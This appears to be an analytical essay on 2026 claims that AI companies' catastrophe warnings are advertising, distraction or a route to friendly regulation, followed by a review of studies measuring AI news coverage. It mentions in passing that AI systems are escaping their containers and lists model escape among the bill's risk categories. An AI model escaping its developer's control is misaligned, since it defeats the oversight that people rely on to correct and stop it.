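Three essays from August and September 2026 renewed the accusation, relying much less on the claim that the products are weak. In the first, *The AI distraction machine*, the British policy scholar Geoff Mulgan (2026) argues that AI executives face a contradiction. To raise capital they have to say that AI will transform everything, but if it will, private companies are hardly the right ones to guide it. He lists seven moves they use to escape this contradiction: distract, amplify, mystify, feint, co-opt, threaten and block.

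"Amplify" refers to the 2023 charge that vague statements about the end of humanity fill the media and divert journalists from facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright abuses. "Feint" means calling for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. Mulgan uses "distract" for both the safety testing of large models and the ethics centres that companies set up in universities, because both pull bright people away from work on enforceable rules. Critics in 2023 said that safety was displacing ethics, whereas Mulgan argues that both can displace law.

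Tim Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, compared two letters published four days apart in July. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations called for wider use of AI models that anyone can download and modify. Employees of the leading AI companies then called for an international effort to slow the most advanced work, and more than 1,300 people signed. Scott thinks the letters lead to the same outcome, though they look like opposites. The first would embed AI throughout the economy, and the second could make a few companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules. The word "could" matters because the second letter came from employees and asked for something that would slow their employers down.

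Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, was the angriest of the three. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026), Stoller accused the executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Stoller conceded that the technology was improving and that some dangerous events had happened, but saw a more immediate danger in letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it.

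These essays mix several charges. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) sorts them into three: that the companies are advertising, that they are distracting people from present harms, and that they want regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that should restrain it. Alexander rejects all three. A fact that disproves one charge may not affect the others.

### Warnings as advertising

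Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, accuses executives of using doomsday warnings to market their software as more capable than it is. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who says that a product could wipe out humanity is also saying that it is enormously powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay more for products they think are powerful.
3. Executives know this and issue the warnings for that reason.

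So the warnings are advertisements.

It is reasonable to infer that a dangerous AI system is powerful, since people don't fear extinction from a weak program. It is less clear that danger attracts customers. A bank that wants software to process loans would not want a system that might escape its control.

Investors may think differently, and the prospectus Anthropic filed for its share sale in October 2026 shows what the company told them. The amended version warned that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) called this a highly scary sentence to find in such a document. An investor could just as easily read it as a growth forecast. But companies also list risks in a prospectus because investors can sue over the ones they leave out, so the sentence is weak evidence of a sales pitch.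 The week before, in *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) had noted that Anthropic's messaging to investors differed from its other rhetoric. If the company thought that talk of catastrophe attracted investors, it had little reason to change the message for them.

Stoller infers motive mostly from timing. Executives raised the alarm over the month before an expected share sale, and Anthropic did go public on 19 November. But Altman, who was issuing similar warnings, said in the same weeks that a share sale by OpenAI would be "ill-advised" for now, which fits poorly with the idea that he was trying to profit from the alarm. Jacob Coxon, who did the most to set off the alarm, was an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares by leaving.

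A subtler and stronger version of the argument is that a company can use fear to sell its own carefulness. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that Anthropic has always positioned itself as the AI safety company. A customer who is nervous about AI has a reason to buy from the firm that seems most nervous too. The strategy works even better if the company's fear is genuine, so evidence of sincerity does not refute the argument.

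### Warnings as distraction

The distraction argument holds only if attention is limited, warnings of extinction use up a good deal of it, and this reduces coverage of present harms and of the companies' conduct. For the argument to be an accusation and not just a regret, the companies must also issue the warnings in order to reduce that coverage.

A front page has limited space, but studies of worry during the pandemic suggest that people's capacity for worry is much less limited. Coxon's warning was also an accusation against two companies, so a reporter who followed it up would have had to ask both for comment.

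The effect on politicians does not look like distraction either. Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI became more salient to the public in one week that September than it had over the past year, and adds that many lawmakers began to call for regulation. Companies that wanted people to stop thinking about them would not have welcomed this attention. It could still have been a narrower kind of distraction if lawmakers busy with catastrophe had less time for wages or copyright.

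In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) makes a related complaint. Butterick grants that AI systems are already escaping their containers, but argues that scenarios in which they go on to design a supervirus mostly keep people afraid and do not lead to realistic policy. This objection was stronger in 2023. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a policy proposal that would require outside evaluators to check AI companies for catastrophic risk, though people may disagree about its merits.

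Mulgan infers the companies' purpose from a pattern of empty statements that goes back to a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. Mulgan names five people from that meeting, including Hassabis and Musk but also Stuart Russell and Tegmark, who were university professors. If professors were issuing the same statements, the pattern alone cannot show that a commercial purpose explains them.

### Warnings as a route to friendly rules

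Alexander calls regulatory capture the most popular of the three stories. It also has the most documents. The argument can do without any claim about motive:

1. Warnings persuade lawmakers that AI needs special rules.
2. Lawmakers turn for help to the companies that issued the warnings, since those companies know the systems best.
3. The companies write rules that suit themselves.

So the warnings bring the companies friendly rules.

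Rules can benefit a company by being so expensive to obey that small rivals give up, or by looking strict while preventing anyone from imposing stricter ones. Bode suspects the companies of wanting both benefits.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials could not use this power to block a model they expected to enable a cyberattack that caused $900 million in damage and injured nobody.

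Even for a model above the threshold, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block it. Hashim reports that the judge would owe no deference to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the companies could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI expected auditors to compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

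The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for the most advanced models, though not state laws on child safety or civil rights. That exception counts against the distraction story, because a company that used talk of catastrophe to escape rules on present harms would have wanted to override those laws too. The FRONTIER Act would override much the same state laws, but Anthropic's draft goes further and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concluded that the draft arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop.

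All this looks much more like protection for AI companies than a barrier to competitors. Cheap audits by unlicensed evaluators would not keep a small competitor out of the market, and the protection from state law would help OpenAI and Google as much as it would help Anthropic. Hashim notes that the draft also improved on the FRONTIER Act in places, with good provisions on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

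*Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who called the ideas in the draft bill sensible policies that the company had been advocating since June. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces, with objections, a longer answer from Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that federal policymakers had wanted to see what Anthropic's published framework might look like as a bill, and that the damage threshold came directly from California law. He said the power to halt a model was substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse, but the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever did. He also said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state law.

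Cimino had compared the court procedure to the way officials handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants strict rules, replied that those hazards are ordinary, while a mistake with advanced AI may be impossible to undo, so officials should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards. Cimino had also said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state safety law only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Mowshowitz did not think this was such a standard.

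On 7 December, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it himself, and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. If his account is accurate, it weakens the idea that company leaders directed a scheme, but it strengthens the second step of the capture argument, because congressional offices turned to the company that had been warning them. The text they received was weaker than what Congress had written itself on the points that mattered most to safety campaigners.

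The third step holds only in part, because the draft has not become law. Safety campaigners attacked it within days, and the company promised changes. Hashim thinks the draft was so weak because Anthropic's business interests won out over its safety concerns, but also because the company wanted protection from a capricious administration that had targeted it. Those explanations are compatible, and the bill's text doesn't show how much weight to give each.

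### Alexander's reply

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with long ties to the AI safety movement, published a three-part reply to the critics on 15 October, the day before the draft came out.

The first argument is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at big AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people full-time, and Bengio turned to activism the same year. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. When Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company,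 although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

The second is that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the risk. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said in a podcast interview that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped that they would cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that they build a coalition of laboratories. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of the company, kept returning to how they could raise more money and win. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the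 greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

The third is that the plots, if they were real, would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's recent history provides decent support for this, because its warnings gave the government a reason to interfere with the company. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes a White House request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored, at the risk of worsening an already poor relationship. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", which a company would not normally try to bring about.

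The worry of unaffiliated experts is a good reply to the claim that companies invented the danger to advertise their products. It doesn't answer the distraction argument, because a warning from Hinton takes up as much of a front page as one from Altman and is probably more persuasive. It may even support the capture argument, since sincere advocates of regulation can help companies that would profit from it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because the laws got rid of their legal competitors. Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in 2023, casting the chief executives who wanted regulation as the bootleggers.

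The executives' early worry is evidence against the idea that they made up their fears to suit the moment, so it weakens the claims about motive in the advertising and distraction arguments. It does not show how they used those fears later. The distrust of Google behind OpenAI's founding may well have been sincere, but it also helped attract backers.

A plot could be dumb and still happen, because companies do adopt bad strategies. Some of the evidence for that comes from the election campaign described below. Alexander's reply also doesn't address critics such as AlgorithmWatch, who think that no plot was needed. The kind of capture he dismisses is the fence, in which the government trusts a few big companies and bans everyone else. Anthropic's draft was a shield, which none of his three points addresses.

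A sincere warning can benefit the person who gives it, and Alexander later supplied an example. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says he would prefer to work for a global pause, but he also describes a fallback he calls Plan C. If nobody can stop the race, the companies that take safety seriously should be as far ahead as possible, so that they can pause at the last moment and use their lead to do research. Someone who believes this will sincerely conclude that Anthropic ought to be winning. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) complains that this has the same result as an openly domineering plan for American supremacy, since both require the good guys to build the dangerous thing first.

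It may be more useful to compare the remedies people propose than to ask how frightened they are. Transformer reported in October that Bengio, who shares Amodei's fears, had advised people who prioritise safety to leave the leading companies. Amodei called for evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic, which released a new model in November, was reining in its own work.

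### Money in the 2026 elections

The companies and their investors also spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network, supports rapid development and lighter regulation. It and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million of that early in the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Brockman was another early backer.

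Public First, on the other side, supports candidates who favour safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) covered Anthropic's donation to the group in February. Public First had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge (2026) analysed campaign records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* and found that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, of which $21.3 million, or 42 per cent, went on supporting or opposing Bores. Mulgan puts the industry's federal lobbying budget for the first half of the year at a little over $40 million, so the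 networks spent about half as much on this one primary. Bores lost in June. He told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

After that, Leading the Future became cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and still had $34 million, according to the same analysis, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost, including their biggest bet, in South Carolina. It was a bad year for Republicans generally, so the losses are weak evidence on whether voters punished candidates for their AI backing.

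The spending is awkward for the view that the AI industry as a whole benefits from alarm, because the industry's biggest donors paid to defeat a man who took the alarm seriously. The records fit Mulgan's "feint" much better than "amplify", at least for OpenAI, whose chief executive warns of danger while one of its leaders and several of its investors finance the campaign against strict rules. Anthropic's spending was consistent with its warnings, but eight months later its draft bill fell short of what the safety campaigners wanted.

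### The charge against the safety groups

Boosters make the same accusation in reverse, saying that safety groups are a front for either left-wing causes or the big companies that would profit from strict rules. Johnston, who founded a watchdog that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, investigated the source of these attacks. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". All nine rose sharply right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, to Leading the Future and similar groups, or to Andreessen's firm.

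This shows who posted heavily but not that anyone coordinated them, because ordinary disagreement would also rise suddenly after a famous resignation. Johnston selected accounts that were pushing the narrative, and without a comparison group we cannot tell how far their views depended on their ties to the industry. To his credit, he reports that some heavy posters had no known link to it and that a few were on the left. He concedes that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

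Some of the boosters' charge is true. Anthropic's $20 million is about a quarter of what Public First had announced by June, and the non-profit at the centre of the network does not have to name its donors. (Leading the Future has a disclosure problem too. It routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.) Donors who worry about AI also pay for journalism. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacks a fellowship programme that places reporters in big newsrooms, and argues that whoever pays for the beat will in time shape it. Dossier is fiercely partisan, but this is a reasonable worry about any funded beat. Like AlgorithmWatch, the article's writer does not think such influence requires a secret agreement.

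The claim that safety groups front jointly for OpenAI and Anthropic is hard to reconcile with campaign records, which show money from the two companies' circles on opposite sides. The narrower claim, that the groups serve Anthropic, is hard to reconcile with the reaction to the draft bill that leaked in October. Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry", and Hashim and Mowshowitz attacked it in detail, whereas a front would have defended its sponsor. On the claim that the groups serve left-wing causes, the tracker kept by Citation Needed shows the Public First network spending $9.3 million in support of Republicans and $7.2 million in support of Democrats.

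Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence leads people to make decisions that leave AI less transparent and in fewer hands. If so, sincere campaigners could, like Yandle's Baptists, strengthen the companies they criticise without being secretly funded by them. This is a claim about effects, so it has to be checked rule by rule. The audits in Anthropic's draft would not have had that effect, because they would have been cheap.

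### What motive can tell us about attention

A warning displaces the same news coverage whatever its writer's motive. Suppose Amodei and Bengio each publish the same warning on the same day, Amodei to raise his company's share price and Bengio out of dread. An editor who gives half a page to either one drops the same other story.

Evidence about motive still helps readers decide how far to trust an executive's estimate of danger when no independent estimate is available, and it gives reporters a reason to read the bill as well as the speech. The leaked draft made news mainly because it clashed with Anthropic's reputation. If the company had never warned anybody, a cautious bill from a large firm would probably have received little coverage. In this case the warnings brought more scrutiny of the company's conduct because they gave people a standard to hold it to.

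The argument over whether Amodei means what he says can also use up attention. It concerns a company's leader, so a count of company-level stories would include it, but readers can follow it for weeks without learning anything about how Anthropic treats its contractors or prices its products.

Critics like to compare AI with tobacco, but historians have the tobacco companies' internal documents. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that doubt was the company's product, because it was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. The case against the AI companies rests instead on timing, lobbying and who stands to gain. If a memo showed an AI executive proposing to talk about extinction to keep reporters away from labour practices, it would settle the question of motive, but someone would still have to count the stories about labour practices to find out whether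 the tactic had worked.

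## What news coverage of AI contains

Researchers were counting AI stories long before the debate over AI executives' motives. Most of their studies measure whether articles are positive or negative. Several record whom reporters quote, and a few examine whom reporters hold responsible when AI does harm. Only a handful have tried to count stories about the power or conduct of AI companies, and most of those used categories that combine the companies with other subjects.

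### How researchers count

A content analysis measures news coverage by labelling articles and counting the labels. Researchers choose a sample of articles, write a codebook that defines each label, have people or software apply the labels, and check how reliable the labelling was. A mistake at any of these steps can change the result.

In *Covering AI in Danish business* (2026), Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg, all trained journalists, studied how Danish media covered Danish companies' use of AI in 2025. Their search of a media archive returned 1,203 articles. A paywall kept them from reading 14, so they went through the other 1,189 by hand. They found 608 irrelevant articles and 83 duplicates, which left 498. More than half of the search results were irrelevant, so a raw count would have greatly overstated the coverage.

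*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) uses six frames taken from earlier research on technology news, including work on nuclear power. One frame, "boon and bane", covers both euphoric stories, in which AI solves everything, and apocalyptic ones, in which it takes over. The others are progress, economic consequences, scientific uncertainty, ethics and public accountability. The public accountability frame includes any call for legal, regulatory, educational or self-regulatory measures. A call for schools to teach digital skills would therefore count, while an exposé of a company's broken promise might not if the writer proposed no remedy.

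To check reliability, several coders label the same articles separately and the researchers measure how often they agree. Some agreement happens by chance, so the researchers correct for it. Zai and colleagues used this correction:

κ = (p − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

Here p is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and q is the number of labels they can choose from. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed no more often than if they had picked labels at random. The eleven coders reached 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for types of speaker, which is decent for judgements this subtle.

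Coders can get a high agreement score even when they disagree about a rare label. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and mark each one that examines a company's conduct. One marks three articles, and the other marks two different ones. They agree on the remaining 95, so κ is (0.95 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.9, although they never marked the same article. Krippendorff's alpha, which accounts for how rare a label is, is about zero for the same two coders. Critics of AI coverage say that stories about company conduct are rare. If they are right, a high overall score is weak evidence that a study's coders could recognise such stories.

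Software can label thousands of articles quickly, but it makes mistakes that people don't. Zai and colleagues compared software with human coders on articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. One program grouped words that tend to appear together and estimated their tone, and another picked out the names of people and organisations. The programs and the coders gave broadly similar results for how common most frames were. But the programs found many more negative positions, probably because they counted gloomy words as negative regardless of context.

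The human coders and the software disagreed even more about who was speaking. The coders attributed 62.6 per cent of the frames to journalists and 3.2 per cent to politicians, while the software identified 14.6 per cent of the voices as journalists and 32.8 per cent as politicians. Journalists seldom name themselves in their own articles, so the software often missed them. Politicians' titles are easy to detect, and the software counted politicians even when a reporter only mentioned them. Newer studies use large language models, which handle context better, but researchers still have to compare the models' labels with those assigned by people.

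### Tone

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman of McGill University used two language models to analyse articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000, a thousand from each region, had turned up in the same search but were mainly about something else and served as a comparison.

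The models rated 33.1 per cent of North American AI stories as negative, against 13 to 15 per cent in the other three regions. They rated even more of the North American comparison stories as negative, 40.8 per cent, so American and Canadian journalists may write negatively about AI because they write negatively about most things. About 42 per cent of the North American AI stories were neutral, the largest group, judging by the paper's regression coefficients.

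The tone questions in Piper and Pearman's appendix, though, are about how the story presents AI. If the models answered the same questions about the comparison stories, which are on other subjects, it is hard to know what the 40.8 per cent measures.

Piper and Pearman also had the models state the moral of each story and reduce it to a few keywords. North American AI stories were more likely than the others to carry a cautionary keyword such as risk, privacy or responsibility, by 15.1 percentage points. When the researchers adjusted for tone, in effect comparing stories with the same tone, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that much of the caution reflects a general habit of negative reporting. This is plausible, but the adjustment may remove too much. If a reporter finds that a chatbot has leaked medical records, the leak will give the story both a negative tone and a cautionary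 moral, so adjusting for tone hides part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

The keywords most distinctive of North American coverage included "greed" and "exploitation" as well as "risk", "skepticism" and "bias". Only people and organisations can be greedy, so at least some of these stories must be about their bad behaviour, which is evidence that the news does cover conduct. The keywords don't show whose greed it was. The word could come from a story about a laboratory that skipped safety tests to beat a rival, or from one about a fraudster who cloned someone's voice.

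The paper's broader categories make the problem worse. Piper and Pearman put "accountability", "transparency" and "justice" in the caution group alongside "risk" and "safety". A report that a company had refused to say where its training data came from would be grouped with a report that AI might escape human control. Anyone who read only the totals would see a contest between caution and innovation, partly because the codebook sorts articles that way.

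Other researchers have found more favourable coverage. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* in the year to June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. Three graduate students coded 40 features of each article, and their agreement was generally above 0.80 on Krippendorff's stricter measure. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent.

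The broadest samples come from CARMA, a firm that measures press coverage for organisations concerned about their reputations. *Hype, hope or harm* covers 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 37 markets in 2025, and its follow-up, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), covers 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026. CARMA writes for communications staff, and the second report ends with advice to them. This audience affects what the firm chooses to count, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

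| Study | Coverage | Favourable | Neutral or mixed | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | Three US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | 46% | 17% | 37% |
| *The Many Morals of AI* | Four North American newspapers, 2022 to 2024 | 25% | 42% | 33% |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | Danish companies' use of AI, 2025 | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide, 2025 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
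| Sanchis | 500 outlets worldwide, first half of 2026 | 47% | 25% | 28% |

These rows measure slightly different things. The Danish team judged only the headline and subheading, which can mislead, as the two *Fortune* headlines about Block did. Vicsek and colleagues weighed the benefits and costs in whole articles. Favourable stories lead in every row except the second, so the idea that journalists are relentlessly hostile to AI has little support inside or outside North America.

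Sanchis's two rows are the easiest to compare because they come from the same firm. They show that the share of negative stories more than doubled in a year. Sanchis attributes the increase to stories about cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, layoffs and military uses of AI. Part of it may come from a change in the sample, because CARMA added eight markets between the two reports.

Tone also varies a lot between outlets in the same country. Before ChatGPT, half of the *Washington Post*'s AI articles focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 27 per cent of the *Wall Street Journal*'s. In Denmark, trade magazines were more positive than national newspapers, and stories about employees or regulation were more critical than stories about strategy or technology. Coverage of AI as a business tool tends to be positive, and it is common. A third of the Danish articles were about companies' strategy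 and market positioning.

### Boosters, doomers and everything else

There is much stronger evidence that newspapers judge AI good or bad than that they present AI as a debate between people who expect paradise and people who expect extinction.

In the sample that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 18 per cent of the articles gave only benefits and 15 per cent gave only costs. About half gave both but gave clearly more weight to one. Few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence or described AI in grand, revolutionary terms. Disappointment that AI had not lived up to earlier promises was more common than hype. The most frequent criticism, in 53 per cent of articles, was that the technology didn't work well enough. That criticism holds up less well now, but it shows what American reporters were thinking about just before ChatGPT.

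Zai and colleagues found much the same in their eight newspapers. Of the 6,841 frames they coded, 802 (12 per cent) were euphoric and 277 (4 per cent) were apocalyptic. The progress frame, which mostly presents AI as a practical help with everyday problems, was more than twice as common as the two combined.

These two studies stop before the 2023 public warnings about extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) cover that period in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o read 42,853 English-language articles, published between January 2022 and October 2024 by outlets in 27 countries, and summarise every harm from AI that the articles described. The model found harms in 16,312 of them. Half of those articles described societal risks, which ranged from lost jobs to election manipulation, and a third described legal risks such as invasion of privacy and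 discrimination. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent. Right-leaning outlets wrote about them somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent).

*Nature*'s editors and others complained in 2023 that talk of doomsday was filling the news. Among the articles counted here, about one in fourteen stories about harm mentioned extinction or loss of control. Critics could fairly answer that a front-page warning signed by famous scientists gets more notice than thirteen stories about privacy, and a count of articles can't show whether that is true.

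The labels that researchers developed by reading the coverage also cover more than a debate between two camps. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, examines 300 randomly chosen articles from the three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues used and sorts them into eight frames: whether the AI boom is a bubble, misinformation, ethics, government policy, culture, work, the environment, and future risks from advancing technology. Booster and doomer arguments could appear in several of these frames, but most of the frames would exist without either group.

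*Method, Mind, and Morality*, by Jacy Reese Anthis, Erik Brynjolfsson and James Evans, combines software analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with interviews of 57 AI professionals. It identifies three main debates: whether to build AI by writing rules or by training ever larger systems, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Only the third resembles the quarrel between doomers and boosters.

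For 2026, Sanchis tracked 16 recurring storylines about AI. The leading four were that AI is a productivity miracle, that it needs guardrails, that it is a trusted partner, and that countries are in an AI arms race. The storylines about AI threatening humanity and AI concentrating power were not among the leading four.

Journalists often organise AI stories around benefits and costs, which supports the first of the four claims, but few of those stories pit boosters against doomers. AFP's September 2026 guide to the camps is not typical of AI coverage. It may be more typical of coverage that month, when Coxon's resignation set off a wave of alarm, but the samples here don't cover that period because they all end by June 2026.

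### Who gets to speak

Research on the sources used in AI coverage usually starts with *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of the Reuters Institute in Oxford. They read 760 articles that six British news outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Industry products, announcements or initiatives prompted nearly 60 per cent of the articles. About a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones on discrimination and privacy.

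In Canada, Guillaume Dandurand, Fenwick McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge reached a related conclusion as part of Shaping AI, a project that studied public debate about AI in four countries. They argued in *Freezing Out* (2023) that the established press had made AI a "cold controversy". There was plenty to argue about, but the way newspapers covered AI kept the disputes from heating up. This complaint differs from the one about boosters and doomers because, if they are right, the trouble in the 2010s was too little argument about AI of any kind.

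Industry has a smaller lead in later counts. In the hand-coded part of the study by Zai and colleagues, journalists did most of the framing. Among the other speakers, people from business supplied about 36 per cent of the frames, scientists about 31 per cent and political figures 9 per cent. Interest groups and ordinary citizens barely appeared.

Vicsek and colleagues looked more closely at how each kind of source affects an article. They asked whether the people a reporter quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion. The stake could be commercial, but they also counted university scientists who talked about systems they were building.

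| Sources in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or no sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The pattern is strong, but it has two possible explanations. Reporters who talk only to a product's makers hear only about its advantages, and this may shape their stories. Or reporters may choose sources to fit the story they have in mind, calling the company if they are writing about a new product, but calling the people a product has rejected if they suspect it of discriminating. Both probably happen. Only a newsroom experiment in which editors assigned the same story to reporters with different lists of contacts could separate the two effects.

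Reporters can also counter their sources with their own criticisms, as they did in the 21 per cent of articles that quoted only interested parties and still emphasised costs. *New York Times* reporters did this in 38 per cent of their articles with only interested sources, and *Wall Street Journal* reporters in 7 per cent.

The articles rarely cited people who might know or care about a company's conduct. Activists appeared in 8 of the 208 articles, and drawbacks dominated in 7 of those. Former employees of technology companies appeared in 32, and more than half of those were mainly critical. Some cited Timnit Gebru, whose departure from Google was a story about how a company treats its staff. Drawbacks also dominated in 63 per cent of the articles that cited government sources, which is evidence against the idea that officials simply repeat what the industry tells them.

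The same groups were still scarce in 2026. Sanchis found that 30 per cent of the leading commentators in AI coverage were chief executives, 25 per cent were other senior executives, 22 per cent were regulators and 14 per cent were academics. Non-governmental organisations and think tanks together made up 3 per cent, and trade unions 1 per cent. CARMA puts journalists at only 2 per cent, against 62.6 per cent in the study by Zai and colleagues, presumably because CARMA counts people who comment in articles and not those who write them.

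Executives dominate the coverage, but they don't always come across well. In the CARMA sample, 11 per cent of the coverage of chief executives and AI was about layoffs. More than half of that was negative and 18 per cent was positive. Sanchis lists Block, Meta, Amazon, Salesforce, HSBC and Barclays among the companies that became focal points for the argument over AI and jobs. The executives in these stories talked about retraining and about AI assisting workers, but Sanchis judges that these messages often couldn't compete with headlines about job cuts.

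### Whom reporters hold responsible

Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, examined how the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* assign responsibility for causing and solving the ethical problems of generative AI. Both newspapers assigned responsibility to society more often than to individuals, which is evidence against the concern that journalists only tell users to protect themselves. We can't tell from this how much responsibility the newspapers assigned to developers, because research of this kind usually groups governments, industries and institutions together as society.

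In CARMA's 2026 sample, governments and regulators were held most responsible for AI's future, at 35 per cent, followed by AI companies and developers at 32 per cent and businesses that use AI at 17 per cent. In 2025, AI companies had ranked ahead of governments. According to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, responsibility had shifted from governments to AI companies in February 2025, after a run of stories that included bans on the Chinese model DeepSeek and the fight between Musk and OpenAI.

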